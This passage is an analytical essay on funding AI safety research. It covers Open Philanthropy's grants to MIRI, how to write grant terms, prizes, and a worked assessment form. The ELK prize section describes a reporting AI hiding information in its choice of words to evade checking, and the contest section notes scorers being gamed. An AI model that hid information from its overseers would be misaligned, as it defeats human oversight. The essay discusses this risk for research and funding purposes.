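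That answers much of the criticism about progress. One outside reviewer had expected no significant future work to come from the paper on late answers, but MIRI had a much better result within months. One adviser noticed the conflict and thought it might lead to something more exciting. None of this shows that logical induction would make AI safer, and MIRI's warning is a poor defence on that point. Dewey's doubts about relevance should count for more than the outside reviewers' doubts about difficulty, because he had many conversations with MIRI's staff over his 100 hours and so had far more of the discussion that the reviewers lacked.

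### Why Open Philanthropy gave money anyway

Open Philanthropy gave many reasons for the $500,000, and fewer than half of them concern MIRI's stated goal.

| Reason | What it counts towards |
|---|---|
| The assessment might be wrong, since few people were qualified to make it | Goal |
| MIRI's research might improve, especially its new work on machine learning | Goal |
| More technical people would work on AI safety | By-product |
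| MIRI would add variety to the field's ideas | Goal and by-product |
| MIRI had done good in ways that were hard to predict and might do so again | By-product |
| MIRI had described the alignment problem early and in detail | Reward for past work |
| MIRI's senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review | Payment for a service |
| MIRI shared the funder's values and could use the money at once | Other |

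A funder's doubt about its own assessment is a good reason to make a small grant, but it could justify funding almost any agenda that is hard to understand. Open Philanthropy had better grounds than usual for relying on such doubt here. Christiano had thought about these problems longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. MIRI was also less likely than most researchers to get funding from traditional sources.

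A variety of views among researchers counts under both stated goals and by-products. MIRI's researchers were unusually pessimistic about standard approaches to safety, so they might find a flaw that others had missed and then a way around it. Even if they found no solution, their warning could improve somebody else's work.

The advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some money for its early writing on the alignment problem. Such a reward may encourage other people to take up neglected problems, but it is a poor guide to what further funding would achieve. MIRI was writing about alignment in depth by 2001, when it was mainly trying to draw attention to the problem, and switched to full-time technical research only in 2013. Its best by-product therefore came from a different kind of work, and was weak evidence that proving theorems about agents would produce another.

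MIRI had also helped to start two educational organisations, the Center for Applied Rationality and SPARC, and had inspired or assisted several researchers. Open Philanthropy took this as a sign of further unpredictable benefits to come. But it also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of alignment, or afraid that working on it would associate them with MIRI. Open Philanthropy expected MIRI to attract more researchers than it drove away, but did not estimate the size of either effect.

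Open Philanthropy later funded one of these by-products directly, with a separate $150,000 grant to MIRI to help programmers and other technical people spend three to six months moving into AI safety. Shlegeris, who managed the programme, described it in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* as paying people to study machine learning for three months. The $500,000 from 2016 could have paid for three such programmes. A funder who mainly wanted more researchers did not need to support HRAD to get them, though MIRI's research may have helped it find good candidates.

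Open Philanthropy had trouble choosing a sum. It thought people could make a case for anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and settled on the figure that would best signal its attitude. A stronger argument for a small grant is that the value of rewarding early work and paying for the review does not grow with the grant. Suppose those two benefits were worth $200,000 together, and each dollar spent on MIRI's research, including any by-products that grow with it, was worth 70 cents spent on the best alternative. The research funded by a $500,000 grant would fall short of the alternative by $150,000, which the fixed benefits would more than cover. With a $1.5 million grant, the shortfall would be $450,000, and the grant would not be worthwhile.

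### From $500,000 to $7.7 million

| Year | General support | Period | Main published reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | The mixture of reasons above |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | A very positive review of logical induction |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Much the same case as before, with a committee choosing the sum |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | The same as in 2019 |

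The 2017 review came from a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found a researcher with that background who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. Most of its advisers' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical of the research, but it now had a stronger case that the work had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. It had also made several other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

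If MIRI's work was as hard to appreciate as Soares said, an enthusiastic review was much better evidence than an unimpressed one. But a funder who asks enough experts will probably find an enthusiast, even for a poor result. If each of ten reviewers had a 5% chance of loving a poor result, the chance that at least one would love it is about 40%. Open Philanthropy did not say how many people had reviewed logical induction. It said that it would not generally make a comparable grant on the strength of such a review alone, and that MIRI's values, thoughtfulness and past work also mattered.

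The 2017 grant covered half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend, and MIRI had to raise the other half elsewhere, according to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017). Open Philanthropy usually avoided paying more than half of an organisation's costs, so that the organisation would not depend on it too heavily. This limit also meant that other donors had to find MIRI worth supporting. By 2020, however, MIRI expected Open Philanthropy to cover about 60% of its budget over the next two years (MIRI 2020).

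The larger grants are hard to square with what Open Philanthropy had written in 2016. It said then that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support two or three years later unless it saw a stronger case that the research was valuable. Its plans for follow-up, at the end of the same document, were looser. It expected to reassess MIRI in more depth after two years, and to renew the grant at that point it would probably need at least one of the following:

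- a stronger case for the relevance of the agent foundations research, and one that was easier to evaluate
- impressive results from the machine-learning agenda
- "new positive impact along some other dimension"

Almost any by-product could satisfy the last of these. Open Philanthropy also gave no probabilities for what MIRI would achieve. Its clearest forecast was a "strong chance" of renewing the grant within a year or so. That came true, but it was a forecast about Open Philanthropy's own behaviour.

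The review of logical induction strengthened Open Philanthropy's case for funding MIRI in 2017, although it supported the quality of the mathematics more than its relevance to safety. Open Philanthropy published no new assessment of the research for its 2019 and 2020 grants, which made up 71% of its general support for MIRI. It wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and it repeated this in 2020.

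A committee of staff and outside advisers chose the sums. Its members read material from each organisation, discussed it, and voted on how to divide a fixed budget among several grantees in the effective altruism community, with the option of saving some for later. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains that the funder then averaged the votes instead of following the majority, because it wanted to leave room for individual judgement. If four members would give an organisation $1 million and a fifth would give it $6 million, the average is $2 million, whereas a majority decision would give $1 million. Averaging suits a funder looking for rare successes because one well-informed enthusiast can double a grant, although a badly informed one can do the same.

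In 2016 Open Philanthropy had compared MIRI's agenda with other research on AI safety. The committee instead compared MIRI with other organisations in one community, some of which did no AI safety research. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that under this arrangement it was giving these organisations less scrutiny than it would have liked, and that other donors sometimes thought its investigations were deeper than they were.

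### What happened to the research

Most of the later money went to a different kind of work from what the reviewers had read. In 2017 MIRI began a new research push, its largest activity for the next few years. Its researchers hoped to find practical foundations for an AI that people could align, without building on the training methods behind modern neural networks. They kept most of this work private. Shlegeris, who worked on it, told members of the effective altruism community that there were many questions about it he could not answer.

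In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (December 2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the problem was too hard or whether the theory was wrong. They had also been moving too slowly, given how soon they thought very advanced AI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project and others looked for new ideas. MIRI decided not to hold its usual winter fundraiser until it had firmer plans to show donors.

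Work on agent foundations, a separate line of research, continued. In 2020 Scott Garrabrant published Cartesian frames, a theory in which the boundary between an agent and its surroundings is worked out rather than assumed. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the explanations one is considering may all be wrong. MIRI singled out both as its most interesting public work of the year.

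MIRI continued this line of work until the end of June 2024, when Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team left to continue it as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such research could produce significant results in time. MIRI considered giving the team a different focus, or letting it raise its own money as a separate group under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided that a full separation made the most sense. MIRI had turned to trying to persuade governments and the public to stop the development of more powerful AI.

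### Judging the grants without hindsight

The 2016 grant was a reasonable hedge when judged by the agenda's goal. Open Philanthropy thought HRAD was less promising than other research but knew it could be wrong, and $500,000 was a modest price for keeping an unusual approach going while it learned more. Refusing to pay $1.5 million a year was just as reasonable. The grant was also defensible when judged by its by-products, though Open Philanthropy never estimated their value. Ana and Ben, the foundation's two reviewers, could both have approved it.

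The 2017 grant was harder to justify by MIRI's stated goal. Dewey had just published his doubts about whether HRAD would apply to real systems, and one favorable review of logical induction did not answer them. The grant also paid for general support while MIRI was moving into a different kind of research. Logical induction showed that MIRI employed excellent mathematicians, but it was much weaker evidence that they could invent an alternative to neural networks. The grant is therefore better defended as a bet on MIRI's researchers, which is partly how Open Philanthropy defended it.

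The grants of 2019 and 2020 are the hardest to defend from the public record. In December 2019 MIRI wrote that it was making steady progress on the new research but was disappointed with the concrete results. A few months later it announced its largest grant ever. Open Philanthropy may have had good private reasons, since the committee read material that outsiders have not seen and some of its members may have known about the unpublished research. But outsiders cannot tell whether Open Philanthropy made the deeper reassessment it had planned, or how the votes divided. Judging by what it published, it did not meet the standard it had set itself in 2016. The looser condition about "some other dimension" could have covered the grants only if Open Philanthropy had named the new benefit, which it never did.

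### Judging them with hindsight

MIRI did not reach its goal by either route. Its leaders stopped treating the 2017 push as their main effort and later lost hope that agent foundations would produce results in time. Halfway through the 20 years, the advisers' warning about deep learning also looks right. The early grants backed a long shot, so failure alone is weak evidence that they were mistakes. It counts more heavily against the 2020 grant, because disappointing results had already begun to appear by then.

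A fair judgement of the grants' by-products has to exclude the most famous one, logical induction, because MIRI had already shown it to Dewey and Christiano before Open Philanthropy made its first grant. At most, the money helped MIRI finish the paper and build on it.

MIRI expected $1.6 million to $2 million from donors other than Open Philanthropy in 2016, and by its own count it received about $2 million from them in 2020, when it was spending more than $7.4 million a year. Without Open Philanthropy's grants, it might well have remained a small group working mainly on agent foundations. The grants made possible a larger staff and much of the new research, so the failed push should weigh more in judging the grants than in judging MIRI as a whole. This comparison is rough, because other donors might have given more if a large funder had not stepped in.

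The best by-products from those years may be one idea and the researchers who later moved to other organisations. In 2019 Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and three colleagues popularised the term "inner alignment", which refers to whether a trained model adopts the goal its developers trained it on. Researchers who test neural networks now use the term widely. According to MIRI, Hubinger also mentored Mark Xu at the start of Xu's work on AI safety. Xu went on to the Alignment Research Center, Hubinger later joined Anthropic, and Shlegeris helped to found Redwood Research.

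These are better by-products than a list of papers, because other organisations have used the idea and hired the people. But all three researchers were already interested in AI safety, and at least some would probably have found other jobs in the field. As with ARC and METR, MIRI deserves credit only for the difference it made, which nobody has tried to estimate. For comparison, the hypothetical fellowship that trains one researcher for $150,000 could have trained 97 people for $14.6 million, if it could have found that many good candidates.

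MIRI's secrecy makes the by-products of its research harder to value and probably made them smaller. MIRI warned that its public work did not represent its research as a whole, so the unpublished part may be better or worse than what an evaluator can see. MIRI kept results private partly because it feared they might speed up dangerous AI, and doing so may have prevented some harm. But researchers elsewhere could not build on ideas they had never read. Although MIRI said publicly that the project had largely failed, it published so little of the work that other researchers could not find out which ideas to avoid.

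## Writing the judgement into a grant

Open Philanthropy wrote down in 2016 what it would need before renewing MIRI's grant, but almost any by-product could have met its loosest condition. A funder can avoid this by deciding what it is paying for before it makes the grant and choosing terms to match.

### Terms for three purposes

A grant made for a goal needs milestones, a deadline and a stopping rule, which is a condition set in advance for ending the work or the funding. A good milestone is a result that failing teams seldom reach, so "submit two papers" is a bad one. Someone outside the team should check whether each milestone has been met. The deadline has to fall early enough for the result to matter. The stopping rule is the hardest to write, because researchers can nearly always think of one more thing to try. It should also cover the case where somebody else, or an AI system, could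 finish the work sooner.

A recent episode at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests what such a rule could save. Sampling's average squared error is proportional to 1/N, so the sum of the errors over all N is infinite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. ARC conjectured that there is always a mechanistic estimator with a finite sum, which would make it slightly better than sampling. ARC hoped to replace its informal idea of "mechanistic" with this formal property and to have AI systems search for estimators that had it.

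ARC's researchers and visitors spent about a person-year on the conjecture. Just before they were due to publish, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample that makes the main conjecture very likely false. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, call the effort a strategic mistake even given what they knew at the start, mainly because they could have predicted that AI systems would probably soon be able to solve such a formal problem. ARC no longer prioritises this line of work, but considers the result only a small reason to doubt its wider agenda. It also published the by-products, including estimators that beat sampling in this way on three kinds of problem.

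A stopping rule could have limited human work on the conjecture to eight weeks, with the best available AI system trying it every month after that. This might not have produced the counterexample any earlier, since the model that found it was not public, but ARC's researchers would have spent much less time on the conjecture.

A grant made for by-products needs a list of outputs, a promise to publish them openly and the names of likely users. The funder can hold back the last payment until the outputs are public, then ask the users what they did with them. The promise needs an exception for results that could help attackers or speed up AI capabilities, and someone other than the team should decide when it applies.

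A grant made to learn whether an agenda is promising should be only large enough to find out. Suppose a $2 million project has a 30% chance of being worth $5 million and is otherwise worth nothing. Its expected value is $1.5 million, so the funder should refuse it. But suppose a $200,000 pilot would give the right answer 80% of the time, whether the project is good or bad, and the funder would pay for the project only if the pilot went well:

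**30% × 80% × $3m − 70% × 20% × $2m − $0.2m = $0.24m**

The pilot is worth paying for. A $400,000 pilot that was right 85% of the time would have a lower net value, about $160,000, because the extra accuracy would cost more than it saved.

The Canadian research organisation CIFAR made four awards of roughly this kind, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026). Each project receives $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. One of them, led by Bei Jiang, addresses ARC's problem of rare failures, but with standard statistical tools. A funder learns most from such an arrangement if it decides at the start which results would justify a second year. It must also be willing to end funding, as ARIA was when it cancelled the machine-learning strand of Safeguarded AI.

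### Five ways to pay

| Instrument | What it mainly rewards | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Project grant | Progress towards a stated goal | Promise milestones that the team has almost reached already |
| General support | An organisation's people and record | Point to whichever past results look best |
| Fellowship | Trained people, usually a by-product | Choose people who would have entered the field anyway |
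| Prize for a stated problem | Whatever the judges can measure | Raise the score without solving the problem |
| Payment after the fact | Results that somebody has found useful | Claim the credit for shared work |

The UK AI Security Institute attaches strict terms to project grants from its Alignment Project. It normally pays researchers monthly in arrears, after they report on milestones, and at the end staff check whether the team has met all the agreed outcomes, according to its *How to apply* page. If a team cannot finish, the funders may end the grant or ask for part of the money back unless there are valid reasons, according to *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). These terms suit work that a team can plan, but they are awkward for an open conjecture, since a mathematician who disproves it in the third month has done well but may have delivered none of the agreed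 outcomes. A funder of theory should state in the grant agreement that a disproof counts as completing the project.

With general support, an organisation can change direction when it learns something, as MIRI did in 2017, and the funder mostly relies on its judgement. The grants website Granted AI reports that Coefficient Giving offered established organisations with a proven record this kind of support through its AI governance call. A funder can keep some check on the organisation without choosing its projects by asking it each year for a few dated forecasts of its own results and reading the old forecasts before renewing the grant.

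Fellowships are the most direct way for a funder to get trained people. The training programme MATS offers places with Coefficient Giving's technical safety team, where fellows investigate grants and help to plan new organisations. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* lists co-authorship of relevant papers, earlier mentorship programmes and work at a safety organisation among the qualifications, though these matter slightly less for generalists. Selecting for such experience is a sensible way to find good grant-makers, but many people who have it would have stayed in the field anyway. Tracking the applicants who narrowly missed a place would give some idea of how many.

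### Prizes

A prize pays only for success, so the researchers carry the risk. A team that must spend $1 million on a 2% chance of proving a theorem would need a prize of $50 million to break even. Prizes therefore work best for problems that many people can attempt cheaply.

Even then, people may lose interest. The AI Alignment Prize, which ran from 2017 to 2019, drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in its four rounds, according to LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety. The two main obstacles were a lack of prestige and the time the contest took to run.

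The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) 2022 prize for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report the information it has, attracted more people. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training method that survived every counterexample on ARC's list. An entry could win by forcing ARC to think of a new counterexample, even if it didn't solve the problem.

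Many people suggested rewarding the reporting AI when its answers helped a second AI with some task. ARC objected that the reporting AI could hide information in its choice of words. Proposals with this flaw could earn only an honourable mention. Proposals that prevented it could win a prize, even though ARC could still imagine the AI hiding information in its answers to questions that people cannot check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon.

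The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals for its contest and paid out $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. Some entries contained ideas and counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. That is a modest return if the money was meant to buy a solution, but ARC had said beforehand that a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. If training a researcher through a fellowship costs $150,000, the contest would have been worth its prize money by bringing two more equally good researchers into the field, though this comparison leaves out the time ARC's staff spent judging entries.

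An entrant could have gamed these rules by adding complications to a bad idea until no listed counterexample applied. ARC could respond by adding new counterexamples during the contest, and it kept the final decision. This discretion led to some unfairness. ARC admitted that it made many fuzzy judgement calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

ARC left most of the judging in its 2026 white-box estimation challenge to a computer. Contestants received the weights of random networks and had to estimate the networks' average outputs with limited computing. According to AIcrowd, the prizes were $50,000 for the first phase and $100,000 for the second, with $80,000 of the second planned for the best scores and $20,000 for the best algorithmic contribution.

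The precise score gave contestants a target to exploit. ARC warned them from the start that they could cheat the software that counted their computing, for instance by changing numbers held in memory. In the forum thread *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, one participant pointed to an entry that used identical amounts of computing on all the private test networks but varying amounts on the public ones, which suggested that someone had tuned it to the public networks. The organisers replied that only results on freshly generated networks would decide the prizes. For the second phase, they also banned any computing outside the counting software and cut each team's daily entries from 50 to 10.

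Those rules protect the score, but ARC also wants ideas that it can extend to trained networks, and an entry can score highly without offering one. Contestants had a reason to keep their best ideas secret while the contest continued. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published methods, reports that one contestant looked through 1,405 graded entries and found that 864 had beaten their own. Hardly any of the 864 had a public explanation, and the leaders had published nothing. Winners must release their code under an open-source licence or lose the prize, according to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording*, but this requirement doesn't apply to everyone who came close.

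The separate prize for algorithmic contributions was meant to fill this gap. Under the Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, it goes to the method that most improves ARC's understanding, and a written explanation greatly increases an entrant's chances. ARC is less interested in careful tuning or in AI-written code that nobody can decipher. This prize is harder to game than the other, and a funder that mainly wants ideas should probably give such a prize more than a fifth of the money.

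### Paying for results afterwards

A funder who pays for finished work doesn't have to forecast anything. When ARC announced its 2022 contest, it also gave four people a total of $11,000 for proposals they had already made. When Open Philanthropy announced the winners of an essay contest, it also awarded the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a completed tournament on existential risk, which was not a contest entry.

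Neither payment could have caused the work it rewarded. Such payments are useful if other researchers start work because they expect to be rewarded too, or if the recipients spend the money well. The second benefit was probably small for the Forecasting Research Institute, which had already received $6.3 million in grants for its future research. Researchers also need salaries while they work, and a funder that wanted to pay for logical induction once its value was clear would still be waiting after ten years.

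Credit is also hard to divide. In a comment on *ELK first round contest winners*, one of the four early recipients estimated that they would have been about half as likely to have their idea without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. They suggested giving Viteri 25% of the prize and believed that ARC did so.

The 25% comes from the Shapley value, a method of sharing credit that averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. Viteri's comment produces nothing if he comes first, but if he comes second it raises the chance of the idea from 50% to 100%, adding half the value. Averaging the two cases gives 25%. Using counterfactual values would have counted some of the credit twice, since Viteri's is 50% and the prizewinner's is 100%. Few prizewinners are this generous, so a funder should ask the people who used a result where it came from.

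### What funders ask for

The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with £15 million. According to the UK AI Security Institute's page *The Alignment Project*, it has since awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, with support from governments, charities and AI companies. Griffin (2026) reports in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* that more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. About one in thirteen succeeded. The successful projects cover mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. Griffin expected a second round in the summer of 2026, but the institute now considers a similar programme unlikely this year.

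Applicants must satisfy all five of these criteria:

| Criterion | What applicants must show | Bears mainly on |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | A well-defined problem that fits the fund's aims | Goal |
| Feasibility | A realistic way to reach the project's goals on time and within budget | Goal |
| Innovation | More than an incremental improvement | Both |
| Actionability | Tangible outputs and a route to the people who could use them | By-products |
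| Team and resources | The skills, record and budget to deliver | Both |

The UK AI Security Institute has no preference between theory and experiment, or between immediate and long-term effects, but its criteria favour some kinds of theory over others. A team with a 2% chance of proving an important theorem cannot honestly call that goal feasible, so it has to propose something easier and mention the theorem as a distant hope. The recommended length of 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 for projects the institute funds directly, also pushes teams towards easier goals. And since a project must meet every criterion, a very valuable goal cannot make up for a lack of tangible outputs, whereas it could in the foundation's sum.

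The fund asks for a route to impact but does little for field-building. It will pay PhD students and postdoctoral researchers to work on a project but won't pay for training, because it expects teams to have the necessary skills already. Publication terms vary from case to case, so a by-product may not become public. None of the five criteria requires an estimate of the odds of success, what would happen without the grant, or the harm that success could do. The UK AI Security Institute's smaller Challenge Fund, which offers £50,000 to £200,000, comes closer to a counterfactual test. According to the institute's *Grants* page, the fund is for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding".

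According to Granted AI, Coefficient Giving expected to spend about $40 million through its call for technical safety research, and was open to spending much more if the applications were good enough. Granted AI lists adversarial machine learning and model transparency among the call's 21 research areas. Applicants begin with a 300-word expression of interest, which is long enough to describe a goal and a method but leaves little room for a careful case about by-products.

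The team behind the call made over $150 million in grants in 2025. When it considers starting a project of its own, its staff write about the project's importance, neglectedness and tractability, which together approximate marginal value. The team also funds field-building directly, including new organisations, so a theory group that applies should expect limited credit for training people as a sideline.

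FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, runs a smaller programme with $12 million from Open Philanthropy. According to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page, the programme considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong record, because it has few people to evaluate applications. The page gives no other selection criteria and does not mention spillovers. The projects it lists include explaining the decisions of superhuman chess and Go programs and testing language models for weaknesses. Nomination saves time and makes it harder to win money with a well-written but empty proposal. It also favours people the nominators already know, which puts unusual formal agendas at a disadvantage.

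### An assessment form

The form below covers an invented proposal in which four researchers ask for $2 million over two years to develop a method that estimates from a network's weights how often the network will produce a forbidden output. A dollar of value means the good that a dollar would do in the funder's next-best grant.

| Field | Reviewer's entry |
|---|---|
| **Goal** | By month 24, the method beats sampling on at least eight of ten trained networks. Outsiders choose the networks, each with a million parameters |
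| **Odds** | 40% that such a method exists × 15% that the team finds it in time × 50% that it works at this size = 3% |
| **Value if reached** | $250m if developers use it × 40% chance that they do = $100m |
| **Share due to the grant** | The chance without the grant is 1.8%, so the share is (3 − 1.8) ÷ 3 = 40% |
| **Goal term** | 3% × $100m × 40% = $1.2m |
| **By-product: public test networks** | 90% chance of delivery × 50% chance of outside use × $400,000 a year × 2 years' lead = $360,000. A contractor would do the same for $300,000, so count $300,000 |
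| **By-product: two trained researchers** | A fellowship would charge $150,000 each. One would have entered the field anyway, so count $150,000 |
| **By-product: theorems on simpler networks** | 60% chance × $200,000 a year × 6 months before an AI system would prove them = $60,000 |
| **Harms** | 5% chance that the method speeds up AI capabilities × $2m = $100,000 |
| **Best alternative** | $2m |
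| **Value of the full grant** | $1.2m + $0.51m − $0.1m − $2m = −$0.39m |
| **Milestone** | By month 6, the test networks are public and the method beats sampling on a trained network of 1,000 parameters that an outsider chose |
| **Stopping rule** | Funding ends if the team misses the milestone. An AI system tries the team's open conjectures every month, and human work stops on any that it settles |
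| **Decision** | Refuse the $2m. Offer $400,000 for six months, and the other $1.6m if the team reaches the milestone |

The full grant is a bad buy, but the smaller offer is a good one. Suppose the team has an 80% chance of reaching the milestone if the project is going to succeed and a 10% chance if it is going to fail. It will then reach the milestone about 12% of the time, and the funder will usually save $1.6 million. The expected cost falls to $0.59 million:

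**$0.4m + 12% × $1.6m = $0.59m**

The funder would wrongly stop a fifth of the successes, which lowers the goal term only to $0.96 million. The test networks are still worth $0.3 million, since the team builds them first, and the other by-products add about $0.03 million. After subtracting the full $0.1 million for harms, the offer is worth about $0.6 million more than it costs, and it would be worthwhile for the goal alone.

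If the odds were 1% instead of 3%, and the grant accounted for the same share of them, the offer would roughly break even, and only because of the test networks. In that case, a reviewer should check the by-product entries very carefully.

The share due to the grant may go out of date soonest. In an Anthropic experiment on reducing deception in a model, the best method AI agents found did better than experienced researchers' ideas. The invented project also has a clear score, so AI agents may be able to do much of it. If they raised the chance of success without the grant from 1.8% to 2.7%, the share would fall from 40% to 10%, and the offer would lose about $0.1 million.

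The team can game the form by suggesting an easy milestone. If 60% of failing projects could reach it, the funder would usually go on to pay the full $2 million, and the offer would lose about $80,000. The reviewer should therefore ask someone who doubts the agenda to help choose the milestone.
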